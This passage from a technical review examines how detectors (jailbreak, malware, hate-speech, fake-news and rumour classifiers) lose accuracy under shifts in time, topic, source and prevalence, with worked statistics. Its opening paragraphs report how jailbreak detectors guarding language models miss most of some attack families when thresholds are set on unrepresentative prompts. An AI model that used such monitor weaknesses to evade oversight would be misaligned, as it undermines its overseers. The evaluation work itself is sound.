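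Thresholds can also be wrong from the first day of deployment if the developer sets them on the wrong kind of harmless item. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied detectors of jailbreaks, prompts that try to make a language model ignore its safety training. They set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On prompts from real users, one detector's false-positive rate ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the language model it monitored. Chance error from using only 200 prompts could explain rates up to about 9%. Equally small samples of real-user prompts gave better thresholds, so the main problem was the kind of prompt.

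Setting the threshold on real-user prompts brought this detector's false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%. Average recall over twelve families of attack then fell from 96.5% to 57.0% with Llama-2, and from 93.3% to 74.2% with Llama-3. The higher recall had depended on a threshold too low for real users. For one family of attacks on Llama-2, recall rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, so a small error in the threshold could make the detector miss most of that family.

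The default threshold of 0.5 is not always the best. When Fomin tested classifiers of malicious prompts on data sets they had not been trained on, a threshold of 0.01 gave the best overall F1, 0.848, compared with 0.793 at 0.5.

Reporting only F1 after a shift makes such failures hard to diagnose. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) set malware detectors' thresholds for 1% false positives on files from 2017 or earlier and reused them on files from 2019 to 2022. The best detector's F1 fell from 0.99 to an average of 0.78. Without the false-positive rates on the later files, a reader cannot tell how much of the drop came from missed malware, extra false alarms or a change in the share of files that were malware.

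A safety margin can help a threshold hold on a new data set. *CARE* (2026), which describes a safety check for medical summaries, transferred thresholds between data sets in 20 combinations. Violations stayed within the intended limit of 15% in 19 of them and reached 15.5% in the other, because the thresholds had started well below the limit. The transferred thresholds were inefficient, however, because each suited the workload of a different data set.

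### Recalibrating scores and resetting thresholds

A detector is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the posts with a score of 0.8 are hateful. A detector can rank items well without being calibrated. *Model validation in machine learning* gives the example of a model that ranks patients perfectly but reports a 10% risk for a group in which 40% have the outcome. To recalibrate a detector, a developer fits a new curve from scores to probabilities, using recent labelled targets and non-targets. If the curve always rises, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, so recalibration cannot restore a lost ability to tell targets from non-targets.

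If only prevalence has changed, the developer can correct the scores using just the old and new prevalence. The correction multiplies the odds of each score by the new prior odds, π / (1 − π), where π is the new prevalence, and divides by the old prior odds. A score of 0.8 that was calibrated on a balanced set has odds of 4 to 1, and the old prior odds are 1. At a prevalence of 1%, the odds become 4 × 0.01/0.99 ≈ 0.04, a probability of 3.9%. A later section discusses how to estimate the new prevalence without labels.

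Correcting for a shift can restore precision but leave a system handling fewer queries, even when the correction is exact. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that act on some inputs and abstain on the rest. In one experiment, the share of queries outside the system's scope rose to 30%, and precision under the old policy fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the exact new shares restored precision to 93.5%, but the system then handled only 45.5% of queries.

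To reset a threshold for a given false-positive rate, a developer needs only recent non-targets. The developer scores them and sets the threshold so that the desired share scores above it. With 200 items, the threshold for a 5% rate falls near the tenth-highest score and the threshold for a 1% rate near the second-highest, so low rates need far more data.

When the target is rare, nearly all unlabelled traffic is harmless, so it can replace labelled harmless traffic for setting a threshold if the desired false-positive rate is much higher than the prevalence. If both are 0.1%, targets may fill most of the top 0.1% of scores, making the threshold too strict. Abbasi and colleagues tried a related method on sessions from new domains, using 200 unlabelled sessions to reproduce the old alert rate. One detector's false-positive rate fell from 50–72% to 22–31%, which is still far too high for rare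 attacks. Another detector's recall dropped to 12–27% when they assumed 2% prevalence.

Concept shift, in which the same item deserves a different label, requires new labels. In *Available Guardrails*, reweighting could not help because the inputs looked the same as before. Recalibrating with new labels restored precision to 91.3% after a 5% shift, but only by roughly halving the share of queries the system handled. After a 10% shift, the recalibrated system abstained on every query.

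### How much data a low false-positive rate needs

Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on n independent non-targets. If its true false-positive rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a detector raises no false alarms on 3,000 non-targets, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate is about 0.1%. Lowering that bound to 0.01% takes about 30,000 non-targets with no false alarms. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors flagged none of 825 non-targets, so its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. Its recall was 76%, so if 0.1% of items were targets, its precision could be as low as 16%.

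A developer who plans for only 3,000 non-targets will often fail to confirm that a good detector meets a 0.1% limit on false alarms. Passing requires zero false alarms, and a detector with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of that. With 30,000 non-targets, a detector can raise up to 20 false alarms and still pass, so this one would pass about 92% of the time.

Checking the false-positive rate on live traffic requires relatively few labels, because reviewers need to examine only the items that the detector flags. Measuring recall requires many more. At a prevalence of 0.1%, reviewers would have to label about 100,000 randomly sampled items to find 100 targets.

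The bound also assumes that the non-targets in the test are a random sample of those the detector will process in use. Three thousand posts by 50 authors contain less information than 3,000 posts by different people, and results on curated prompts are weak evidence of how a detector will perform with real users. A November test with no false alarms would not have ruled out the ones that Canale's detector raised in January.

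## How fast does a detector decay over time?

The malware detector in Canale's experiment raised too many false alarms in some months, but nearly a year after training it still ranked almost every malicious file above the harmless ones. Other detectors lose the ability to recognise their target. Measuring that loss requires a forward split and a test period long enough to score each month separately.

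### The TESSERACT experiments

The standard reference on forward splits is *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018), a study of Android malware. It used 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, taken from the research archive AndroZoo. It counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged it, and as harmless if none did. Leaving out apps with one to three flags, about 13% of the archive, probably made the task easier.

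They tested two well-known detectors. Drebin fits a linear boundary to features of an app's code, such as the permissions it requests. MaMaDroid uses decision trees on patterns in which functions call which. The tests had to meet three constraints:

1. Every training app predates every test app.
2. Malware and harmless apps come from the same periods. Otherwise a detector can separate them by age, for example by whether an app uses a recently introduced Android function.
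3. The test set has a realistic share of malware. Estimates for Android ran from 6% to 18.8%, and the study used 10%.

The F1 scores below are for 10% malware in both training and test sets.

| How the study divided the apps | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Testing on apps older than the training data | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
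| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Much of the difference between the first and last rows comes from malware families, which are groups of programs that share code. Random folds nearly always leave some members of each family in the training data, just as they leave some posts by each author. After launch, families appear that were not in the training data. Older apps were easier than newer ones because a later training set still contains variants of old families.

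Breaking the second constraint raised MaMaDroid's score from 0.32 to 0.65. Breaking the third constraint can hide the decay entirely. With 90% malware in both the training and test sets, the forward split gave F1 scores of 0.94 for Drebin and 0.96 for MaMaDroid. But a program that flagged every app in that test set would have 90% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 score of 0.95.

Under all three constraints, the detectors failed mainly by missing malware. Over the two test years, Drebin missed 3,851 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 965 harmless ones, about 1.5% of all harmless apps. MaMaDroid caught an average of only 20% of each month's malware.

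Some of this loss came from a badly placed decision boundary, much like the threshold problems in the previous section. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised the malware share in MaMaDroid's training data from 10% to 50%, its average monthly F1 rose from 0.32 to 0.53 without any newer data, but false alarms also rose from 274 to 4,160.

### Area under time

Scoring a detector every month gives a curve, which is awkward to compare across detectors. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore introduced AUT, the area under the curve of performance over time. If the scores in n successive periods are f₁ to fₙ, then:

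AUT = [(f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (fₙ₋₁ + fₙ)/2] / (n − 1)

For F1 scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, the three averages are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, so:

AUT = (0.85 + 0.75 + 0.65) / 3 = 0.75

A detector that scored 0.75 in every period would have the same AUT, and so would one that improved from 0.60 to 0.90. AUT therefore measures a detector's average performance over the period, not its rate of decay. It also depends on the length of the test, since the first three scores alone give an AUT of 0.80.

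A longer test changed one of the study's conclusions. Over 24 months, a neural network using Drebin's features had an AUT of 0.64 against Drebin's 0.58, although the two had scored about the same in cross-validation. The network's advantage came mostly in the second year. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, repeated the comparison on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, again training on 2014. F1 scores in cross-validation were 0.85 for Drebin and 0.84 for the network, and they fell to 0.47 and 0.36 on the forward split. AUT, which averages the monthly scores and so need not equal the overall F1, was 0.50 for Drebin and 0.49 for the network.

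Kan and colleagues also computed AUT for each quarter, which gives a better picture of the speed of decay:

| Months after training | Drebin | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 7–9 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 13–15 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 19–21 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 25–27 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 31–33 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 43–45 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 46–48 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Drebin was already ten points below its cross-validation score in the first quarter. It then hardly changed for six months, lost a third of its score by months 13–15, and later recovered twice before falling to 0.14. A team that watched it for nine months would have concluded it was stable. The two detectors mostly rose and fell together, which suggests that the apps, or the features both detectors used, caused the changes more than the learning method did.

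### Why later years are not always worse

*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 2025. It trained detectors on apps from 2013 and tested them separately on apps from 2014, 2016–2017 and 2018–2025, leaving out 2015 because AndroZoo had too few usable apps. The division into near and far years follows *AnoShift* (Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced it for ten years of traffic to decoy computers at Kyoto University. Anomaly detectors trained on traffic from 2006–2010 did worse than chance on traffic from 2014–2015, when attacks had come to resemble the normal traffic of the training years.

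These are the McNdroid results for one detector, a set of decision trees called LightGBM:

| Test years | F1, code features | AUC, code features | F1, code features and call graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 2016–2017 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| 2018–2025 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.48 |

Nearly all the loss came in the first few years. With the call graph, a record of which functions call which others, the detector did better on data from 2018–2025 than on data from 2016–2017.

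The published spread around the 2016–2017 average of 0.40 implies that the detector scored roughly 0.7 in one year and 0.1 in the other, and the sudden collapse almost certainly came in 2017. Between 2016 and 2017, the number of apps from the kuguo family fell from 4,025 to 3, and from the dowgin family from 2,259 to 32. Both had been among the largest families in 2013, the training year. The dnotua family, with only 2 apps in the training year, grew from 35 to 3,547. In 2019 kuguo and dowgin returned, with 679 and 980 apps, so the detector could again recognise some of the apps. Detectors of synthetic images can face a similarly sudden change when a new generator appears, as a later section describes.

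The F1 scores for the later years also reflect a change in prevalence. Malware made up 40% of the apps in 2013, 62% in 2020 and only 1.3% in 2025. A detector with a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 5% would have an F1 of 0.63 at a prevalence of 40% and 0.19 at 1.3%. The change in prevalence probably explains why, for all six detectors that used code features, F1 was lower in 2018–2025 than in 2016–2017 while AUC was higher. The earlier drop in F1 reflected worse detection, since AUC also fell sharply between 2014 and 2016–2017 and malware was about as common in both periods.

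### Slower drift in Windows and PDF malware

Kan and colleagues found milder drift in two other kinds of malware. For Windows programs, they used EMBER, a data set of 403,730 files from 2017 and 2018. A detector trained on the first three months had an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months. Its F1 dropped after January 2018 and then settled at a lower level.

The Windows result is hard to compare with the Android one. More elusive malware was deliberately included in the 2018 EMBER data, which explains some of the drop. But 37% of the files were malware, which raises F1 compared with a test set with 10% malware, and a file counted as malware only if at least 40 antivirus engines flagged it.

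The PDF data covered 14 weeks in 2012. A detector trained on the first four weeks had an AUT of 0.97 over the other ten, with small dips in weeks 3 and 5. On Android, Drebin scored 0.75 over a similar span. Prevalence makes this contrast stronger, because only 6.5% of the PDFs were malicious, a smaller share than in Drebin's test set. Kan and colleagues suggest that the PDF format changes little and that many attacks rely on embedded JavaScript, which may make them easier to identify. They also note that ten weeks may be too short for drift to show.

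Windows detectors can score much worse over longer periods, as they did in EXE-Bench on files two to five years newer than the training data.

### Changing language

Hateful language changes too, as words gain new meanings and new words appear. "Gammon", for example, went from meaning ham to being a political insult in Britain. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, tested 20 language models and moderation tools on 3,000 English Reddit posts from a Singaporean data set, dated 2017 to 2022. They gave the models no examples and asked them to call each post "respectful" or "toxic". These are some of the F1 scores for hateful posts:

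| Model | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| FLAN-T5-xl (open model) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Perspective API (Google) | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa, one adversarial round | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| RoBERTa, four adversarial rounds | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

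The scores vary from year to year, and for most models F1 fell on hateful posts and rose on non-hateful ones. Di Bonaventura and colleagues attribute this to models relying on older word associations. However, every model with a known data cutoff had training data reaching at least into 2021, so most of the posts were no newer than that data and the test isn't a strict forward split.

A change in prevalence explains most of the trend. The share of hateful posts fell from about 50% in 2017 to about 30% in 2022, judging by the scores of models that labelled almost nothing hateful. Given those shares, GPT-4o's published scores imply a recall of about 80% in both years and a false-positive rate that rose from about 30% to 36%. The fall in prevalence alone would have reduced its F1 from 0.76 to 0.64. For mT0-large, the model that the paper uses to illustrate the trend, both rates were practically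 the same in 2022 as in 2017. The yearly swings are also partly noise, since the 2017 scores are consistent with a sample of only about 120 posts.

The RoBERTa rows show whether adversarial training helps. In each round, people wrote posts to fool the current version of the model, and these posts were added to the next version's training data. Macro F1, averaged over both classes and all years, was 0.598 after one round, 0.553 after two, 0.564 after three and 0.592 after four. The extra rounds did not improve the score, and the difference between the first version and the last is too small to matter.

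In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested the effect of new words by replacing one word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage of the same meaning, such as "doomscrolling". The correct label should stay the same, and prevalence cannot change. Six of the 20 models changed their answer on more than 10% of the sentences, and GPT-4o did so on 9.4%. RoBERTa changed 3.5% of its answers after one adversarial round and between 5.0% and 6.5% after further rounds. This is better evidence that new vocabulary causes errors, although some answers might have changed with any substitute word.

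The paper also argues that standard hate-speech benchmarks are unreliable over time, because a model's rank on them did not predict its rank on the dated posts. Rank correlations for four benchmarks ranged from −0.15 to −0.28, but with 20 models, all the 90% confidence intervals included zero. The ranking on dated posts used average F1 over six years, which measures overall accuracy on this collection more than stability. The weak correlations could come from differences between Singaporean Reddit posts and the benchmarks' material.

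### What retraining recovers and what it costs

The obvious reply to decay is to retrain on recent data. Kan and colleagues retrained both Android detectors every month for four years, using labels for some or all of the month's apps. When they labelled only some, they chose those about which the detector was least certain. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 items a day, which gives the working days in this table:

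| Share labelled each month | Labels in four years | Days of labelling | AUT, Drebin | AUT, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 25 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 20,127 | 252 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 629 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 201,490 | 2,519 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The first 1% of labels brought nearly half of the possible gain. Even with everything labelled, Drebin scored six points and the network two points below their cross-validation scores. Labelling that much would take longer than the four years themselves. In the earlier two-year study, the remaining gap for Drebin was larger, 0.82 against 0.91. Some gap is expected because each month can bring new families.

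A team can also set uncertain apps aside for inspection without changing the detector. In Pendlebury and colleagues' tests, this raised Drebin's AUT from 0.58 to 0.72 but quarantined 10,283 apps, about one in seven. MaMaDroid's AUT fell from 0.32 to 0.28, so its confidence was a poor indicator of which apps it had misclassified.

The retraining results are probably optimistic, because the labels were better than a real team would have had. Antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle, and both studies used apps old enough to have settled verdicts. A team that waited for these verdicts would always train on data at least a year old. In Kan and colleagues' quarterly figures, Drebin's score was 0.62 in months 10–12 after training and 0.50 in months 13–15, so a year's delay could cancel much of the benefit of retraining.

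Using early verdicts avoids the wait but adds wrong labels, possibly for the apps that matter most. Kamol and colleagues found that a detector was less certain about apps whose labels were later revised than about other apps. In 2016 the average entropy of its predictions, a measure of uncertainty, was 0.48 for revised apps and 0.34 for the rest. Choosing the least certain apps for labelling would therefore tend to pick those with unreliable early verdicts. The gap had nearly disappeared by 2023–2025, but few revised apps were available for those years.

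They also tested monthly retraining over the longer period, using a method designed for Android malware and a fixed number of labels each month. With code features, F1 over 2018–2025 was 0.62 with 50 labels a month, 0.67 with 100, 0.70 with 200 and 0.71 with 400. Detectors without retraining had scored between 0.28 and 0.36, so even 50 labels, less than a day's work, made a large difference, while going from 200 to 400 added almost nothing. The best score was still 25 points below the 0.96 for 2014, though the rarity of malware after 2022 accounts for some of that. The choice of method mattered more than the number of labels, since another method, CADE, reached only 0.21 with 400 labels.

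These experiments retrained on a fixed schedule. Drift alarms, which a later section covers, are meant to tell a team when retraining is needed.

Language models might make retraining unnecessary if they judge what an app does instead of matching it to old examples. In *Moirae*, Zeng, Xian and colleagues (2026) ran each app in an emulator for two minutes and had several language-model agents examine the screenshots, the interface and the system calls. The agents had no training on labelled apps. Their accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% for each year of apps from 2017 to 2021, while the accuracy of a conventional detector trained on apps from 2011–2016 fell from 92.5% to 61.5%. The agents still missed more malware in later apps, and their recall fell to about 77% in 2021, partly because some malicious behaviour did not start within the two minutes.

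Over the whole five years, the agents' accuracy was 89% and the best conventional detector's was 85%, but this gap overstates the agents' advantage because the two test sets had different shares of malware. Judging from the published scores, malware made up about a quarter of the agents' test set and half of the conventional detector's. On a set split evenly between malware and harmless apps, the agents' error rates would give an accuracy of about 87%. The agents also used between 100,000 and a million tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, for each app.

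This was also not a forward split for the language models, which came out years after the apps and may have learned from published descriptions of the same malware. Zeng and colleagues' conventional detectors did not have this advantage. A fair test of whether the agents resist decay would use only apps that appeared after the language models' training data ended.

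## Does a detector work on topics and sources it has not seen?

A detector can encounter unfamiliar material even if no time has passed since training. News sites and social media constantly introduce new events and publishers, and false news detection is a well-studied example of the problem this causes. Whether an article is false depends on facts outside it, but a detector that uses only the text must rely on wording, names, subject and style. Any of these can be a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in one collection but fails in the next.

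### How a detector learns the publisher

Checking articles one by one takes a lot of work, so many data sets give every article the label of its publisher. Suppose a data set has 1,000 articles from unreliable publishers, 300 of them false, and 1,000 from reliable publishers, 20 of them false. A detector that recognises the publishers and ignores what the articles claim would match every label. Judged by whether the articles are actually false, it would catch 300 of the 320 false ones, but 70% of its flags would be wrong. It would also have no basis for classifying articles from a new publisher.

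The fake-news corpus that Verma audited is an extreme case. All its real articles came from one news agency, Reuters, and all its fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier given only the "subject" field reached an F1 of 1.0, because the two classes used different subject labels. Without that field, a simple word-based classifier scored 0.994, and removing the agency's name and duplicate articles lowered this only to 0.981. Also deleting the 1,000 most informative single words lowered it to 0.926. Words that indicated a real article included "said" and the names of weekdays, while "video" and "featured image" indicated a fake one.

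Verma's topic split, described earlier, was therefore a lenient test, since the real articles in both the training and test sets came from Reuters. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model that is still larger than the word-based classifiers, did badly on it anyway. It slightly beat those classifiers on the random split, with an F1 of 0.999, but on the new topics, at matched prevalence, it scored only 0.69, compared with 0.94 for the best word-based classifier. Its validation score of 0.9995 did not reveal this weakness because the validation articles covered the training topics.

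Verma also tested the models on LIAR, a collection of short political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. The models' AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Some of this failure may be due to length, since the statements average 18 words and the training articles average 415.

### New publishers and new politics

A more varied training set makes it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising a few publishers. For *Yesterday's News*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) assembled 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, dated 2017 to 2022. They removed duplicates and masked publishers' references to themselves, which made it difficult to identify a publisher from an article. Each article's label still came from a rating of its publisher.

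They then trained a detector on most of the data and tested it on a category they had left out. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, which are 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification and depend less on prevalence than F1 does.

| Left out of training | Score on familiar categories | Score on the category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience sites | 0.43 | 0.42 |
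| The smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| The least frequent publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Other years | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| "Questionable" sources | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |

The COVID-19 result is evidence that a new event doesn't always make a detector fail. However, the test used the same publishers, with the same labels, as the training data. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that established publishers wrote about the pandemic much as they had written about earlier news. The test therefore shows that a detector can still tell reliable publishers from unreliable ones during a new event, but not that it can recognise a false claim about that event.

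Political leaning mattered much more than topic. The detector also did badly on "questionable" sources, probably because these try to look like reliable ones, while conspiracy sites tend to discuss different subjects. The moderate drop measured for new publishers may understate the real one, because the most prolific of them contribute most of the articles, so their results can hide failures on the others.

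### Leaving out one event at a time

Research on rumours has a similar problem with events. To build a data set, researchers often take a story from a fact-checking site, search Twitter for its keywords, and give every matching post the story's label. Wu and Hooi (2022), in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, found 80 posts about the death of the actor Paul Walker in one such set. All 80 were labelled "true", and 78 contained his name, so a detector tested on a random split can score well by learning that "Paul Walker" means "true".

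Wu and Hooi tested eight detectors on random splits and on splits grouped by event. The four classes were about equal in size, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Data set | Accuracy, events mixed | Accuracy, events separated |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 74–89% | 31–43% |
| Twitter16 | 73–90% | 29–44% |
| PHEME | 58–69% | 37–43% |

The drop was smaller on PHEME, where journalists had labelled posts individually. *Interpretable Rumor Detection in Microblogs by Attending to User Interactions* (2020) had already reported that another detector's F-score on PHEME fell from 77.4 on a random split to 39.9 when the training and test posts came from different events.

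Wu and Hooi's remedy was to learn each account's style from several of its posts, which raised accuracy on new events by an average of 14% over the best competing method. This works because most accounts in the data posted only one class of rumour. The method depends on the account instead of the event, and may help less with accounts that have posted little.

Leaving out each event in turn produces several scores, which researchers usually combine into one. Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga (2018), in *All-in-one*, did this for the five largest PHEME events, classifying rumours as true, false or unverified. They also published the separate results:

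| Event left out | Rumours | Most common label | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie Hebdo shooting | 458 | true, 42% | 37% | 0.33 |
| Sydney siege | 522 | true, 73% | 58% | 0.35 |
| Ferguson unrest | 284 | unverified, 94% | 34% | 0.19 |
| Ottawa shooting | 470 | true, 70% | 65% | 0.35 |
| Germanwings crash | 238 | false, 47% | 42% | 0.43 |
| All five pooled | 1,972 | true, 51% | 49% | 0.40 |

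The pooled F1 is higher than the scores for four of the five events, and twice the score for Ferguson. Ferguson had only ten true rumours and eight false ones, and the classifier failed almost completely on these two labels, which count for two-thirds of Ferguson's macro F1. In the pooled data, these 18 rumours have little effect because they are among about 1,400 true and false ones from all five events. The unverified Ferguson rumours probably raised the pooled score, because nearly every Ferguson rumour that the classifier labelled unverified was unverified.

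Pooled accuracy also obscures the poor result on Ferguson, the worst event, because Ferguson supplied only 14% of the rumours. Even if the classifier had been wrong about every one of them, pooled accuracy would have fallen only from 49% to 44%. A platform that used the classifier during the Ferguson unrest would have got 34% accuracy. The other four events were poor training data for Ferguson because only 18% of their rumours were unverified.

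Reported scores on PHEME are much higher for newer methods. *Lifelong Evolution* (2025), which combines a large and a small language model, had accuracies of 82% to 87% on five new events. But the method uses labelled samples and recent knowledge to adapt to each event, so these scores measure adaptation as well as transfer. The classes also seem to have been unbalanced. For the event with the highest accuracy, the F1 of 91.5% implies that between 69% and 82% of posts belonged to the class the F1 was calculated for, so always predicting that class would have given an accuracy in that range. The PHEME events also date from 2014 and 2015, so a recent language model's training data may include how the rumours turned out.

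*LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent* (2025) avoids part of this problem by training on rumours from before the pandemic and testing on COVID-19 tweets. Its method generalised better than older methods, but this comparison does not show how much accuracy it lost on the new event.

### Tests in which the shortcut reverses

Leaving out an event or a publisher changes many features at once, so the result does not reveal which feature the detector had used. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, built tests that isolate one feature at a time:

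1. Run a separate classifier over the data to label each item's sentiment, for example, as positive or negative.
2. Train the misinformation detector only on real items with a negative tone and false items with a positive tone.
3. Test it on the opposite combinations, real items with a positive tone and false items with a negative one.
4. As a control, train the same detector on a random sample of equal size.

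A detector that ignored tone would do about as well as the control. One that relied on tone alone would get every test item wrong. These are the average accuracies for a detector based on the language model DeBERTa, over 16 data sets (15 for sentiment):

| Feature | Control | Feature reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 81% | 57% |
| Style (subjective or neutral) | 82% | 73% |
| Topic | 82% | 73% |
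| Perplexity (how predictable the wording is) | 81% | 54% |

The individual results behind these averages are unreliable because the test sets had between 2 and 92 items, and Wan and colleagues reported the best of five runs. Some drops may also be unrelated to the feature. If nearly every item in a data set is neutral in style, step 2 produces training data that are almost all false, and step 3 produces a test set that is almost all real. This probably happened in the two data sets with the worst results for style (0% and 14%), which consist of plain factual statements.

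A second experiment avoided this problem by adding the feature deliberately. A language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rewrote items in contrasting styles, such as formal and informal. The researchers could then pair each label with one style in training and swap the styles in the test without changing the share of false items. DeBERTa's average accuracy fell from 80.2% to 19.2% for sentiment, 6.7% for formality and 6.4% for simple or complex word choice.

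The rewriting did not destroy the information the detector needed. When Wan and colleagues split the rewritten items at random, accuracy hardly changed, and human judges could usually tell that the two versions stated the same facts. Training on texts with planted sentiment also made the detector better at classifying sentiment in unrelated data, which is direct evidence that it had learned to pick up on sentiment.

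A complete reversal is more severe than most real shifts. On a new topic, a link between tone and truth is more likely to weaken or disappear, and if it disappeared, a detector that relied on it would do no better than chance. The 6% therefore shows how completely a detector can depend on a shortcut, but it doesn't predict how well a detector will do on new topics.

Two language models, Llama 3 and Mistral, judged the items without any training on them, so they could not have learned the planted link. They were hardly affected. However, Llama 3 was only 59% accurate on the original texts and Mistral 54%, where guessing would score about 50% because about half the items were real. Both models are also small and old by current standards.

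Wan and colleagues' remedy is to have a language model rewrite every text before training and again before classification. They tried a paraphrase, a summary of the facts, and a version with neutral sentiment. DeBERTa's average accuracies were:

| Planted feature | No remedy | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 19% | 23% | 45% | 44% |
| Formality | 7% | 53% | 49% | 51% |
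| Word choice | 6% | 57% | 34% | 42% |

The largest gain the paper reports, 838%, is another detector's rise from 6.8% to 63.9%. None of DeBERTa's scores came near the original 80%, so the rewriting must have either left some of the shortcut in place or removed useful information too. Planted features that imitated the author's age or gender barely affected the detector, and in those cases the remedy lowered its score by one to five points.

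Even a perfect remedy would not let a detector check facts. Wan and colleagues turned questions and answers into short statements, such as one giving the date of the last Moon landing, and made false versions by changing only the answer. Trained detectors did only slightly better than guessing at telling the true statements from the false ones.

### Propaganda from unfamiliar sources

Faye, Icard and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*, tested whether more abstract features would transfer better than words. They used 3,219 English articles from propaganda sites and 1,004 from mainstream newspapers, mostly about the war in Ukraine. The text-only detector used averaged numerical representations of word meanings. The hybrid detector also used the article's genre, its topic and counts of 23 persuasion techniques, such as exaggeration. The "lite" hybrid grouped these techniques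 into six categories.

The researchers divided the articles at random and in three other ways. The source split put different sites and newspapers in the test. For the political split, they trained on mostly left-leaning newspapers and tested on right-leaning ones, and for the credibility split they went from high-credibility to low-credibility newspapers. Each cell gives accuracy, then F1 for propaganda:

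| Split | Hybrid | Hybrid lite | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.1%, 87.5% | 79.5%, 88.5% | 79.5%, 88.5% |
| Source | 79.5%, 88.4% | 34.2%, 31.4% | 20.5%, 0% |
| Political | 69.9%, 81.7% | 67.1%, 79.7% | 79.5%, 88.5% |
| Credibility | 79.5%, 87.0% | 56.2%, 69.8% | 20.5%, 0% |

Faye and colleagues conclude that the hybrid is the most robust of the three detectors. But a program that called every article propaganda would score exactly 79.5% and 88.5%, and one that never did would score 20.5% and 0%. The text-only detector's scores match one of these pairs in every split. It appears to collapse on new sources because it switches from one constant answer to the other, and its random-split score is no evidence of skill.

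The hybrid did little better in most splits. All the published accuracies are multiples of 1/73, which suggests test sets of 73 articles, 58 of them propaganda. If so, the hybrid correctly identified only 1 of the 15 mainstream articles in the random split, 1 in the source split and 2 in the political split. It identified 8 in the credibility split, but missed 8 propaganda articles.

These results can't show how much a change of source harms a working detector, because the detectors barely worked on familiar sources. The weakness was probably in the training, since an earlier study had reached 99.7% accuracy on the same English articles with the language model RoBERTa. The political and credibility splits were also only a partial test of new sources, because the newspapers changed between training and testing but the propaganda sites stayed the same.

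### High accuracy between data sets

*E-CaTCH* (Mousavi, Abdollahinejad and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable transfer results. Their system groups posts with similar text into events, combines each post's words and image, and tracks how an event's posts change over time. They trained it on one data set and tested it on another without further training. The last column shows the same paper's in-domain results as a control, where the training and test data came from the same data set.

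| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | In-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakeddit (Reddit posts) | Indian elections | 88.2% | 89.8% |
| Fakeddit | COVID-19 tweets | 87.8% | 89.5% |
| Indian elections | Fakeddit | 89.5% | 95.5% |
| COVID-19 tweets | Fakeddit | 89.1% | 95.5% |

Taken at face value, the scores fell by two points when the detector moved between data sets in one direction and by six in the other. This is far better than the near-chance results Verma found on LIAR. Wan and colleagues also measured large drops when they moved DeBERTa between data sets.

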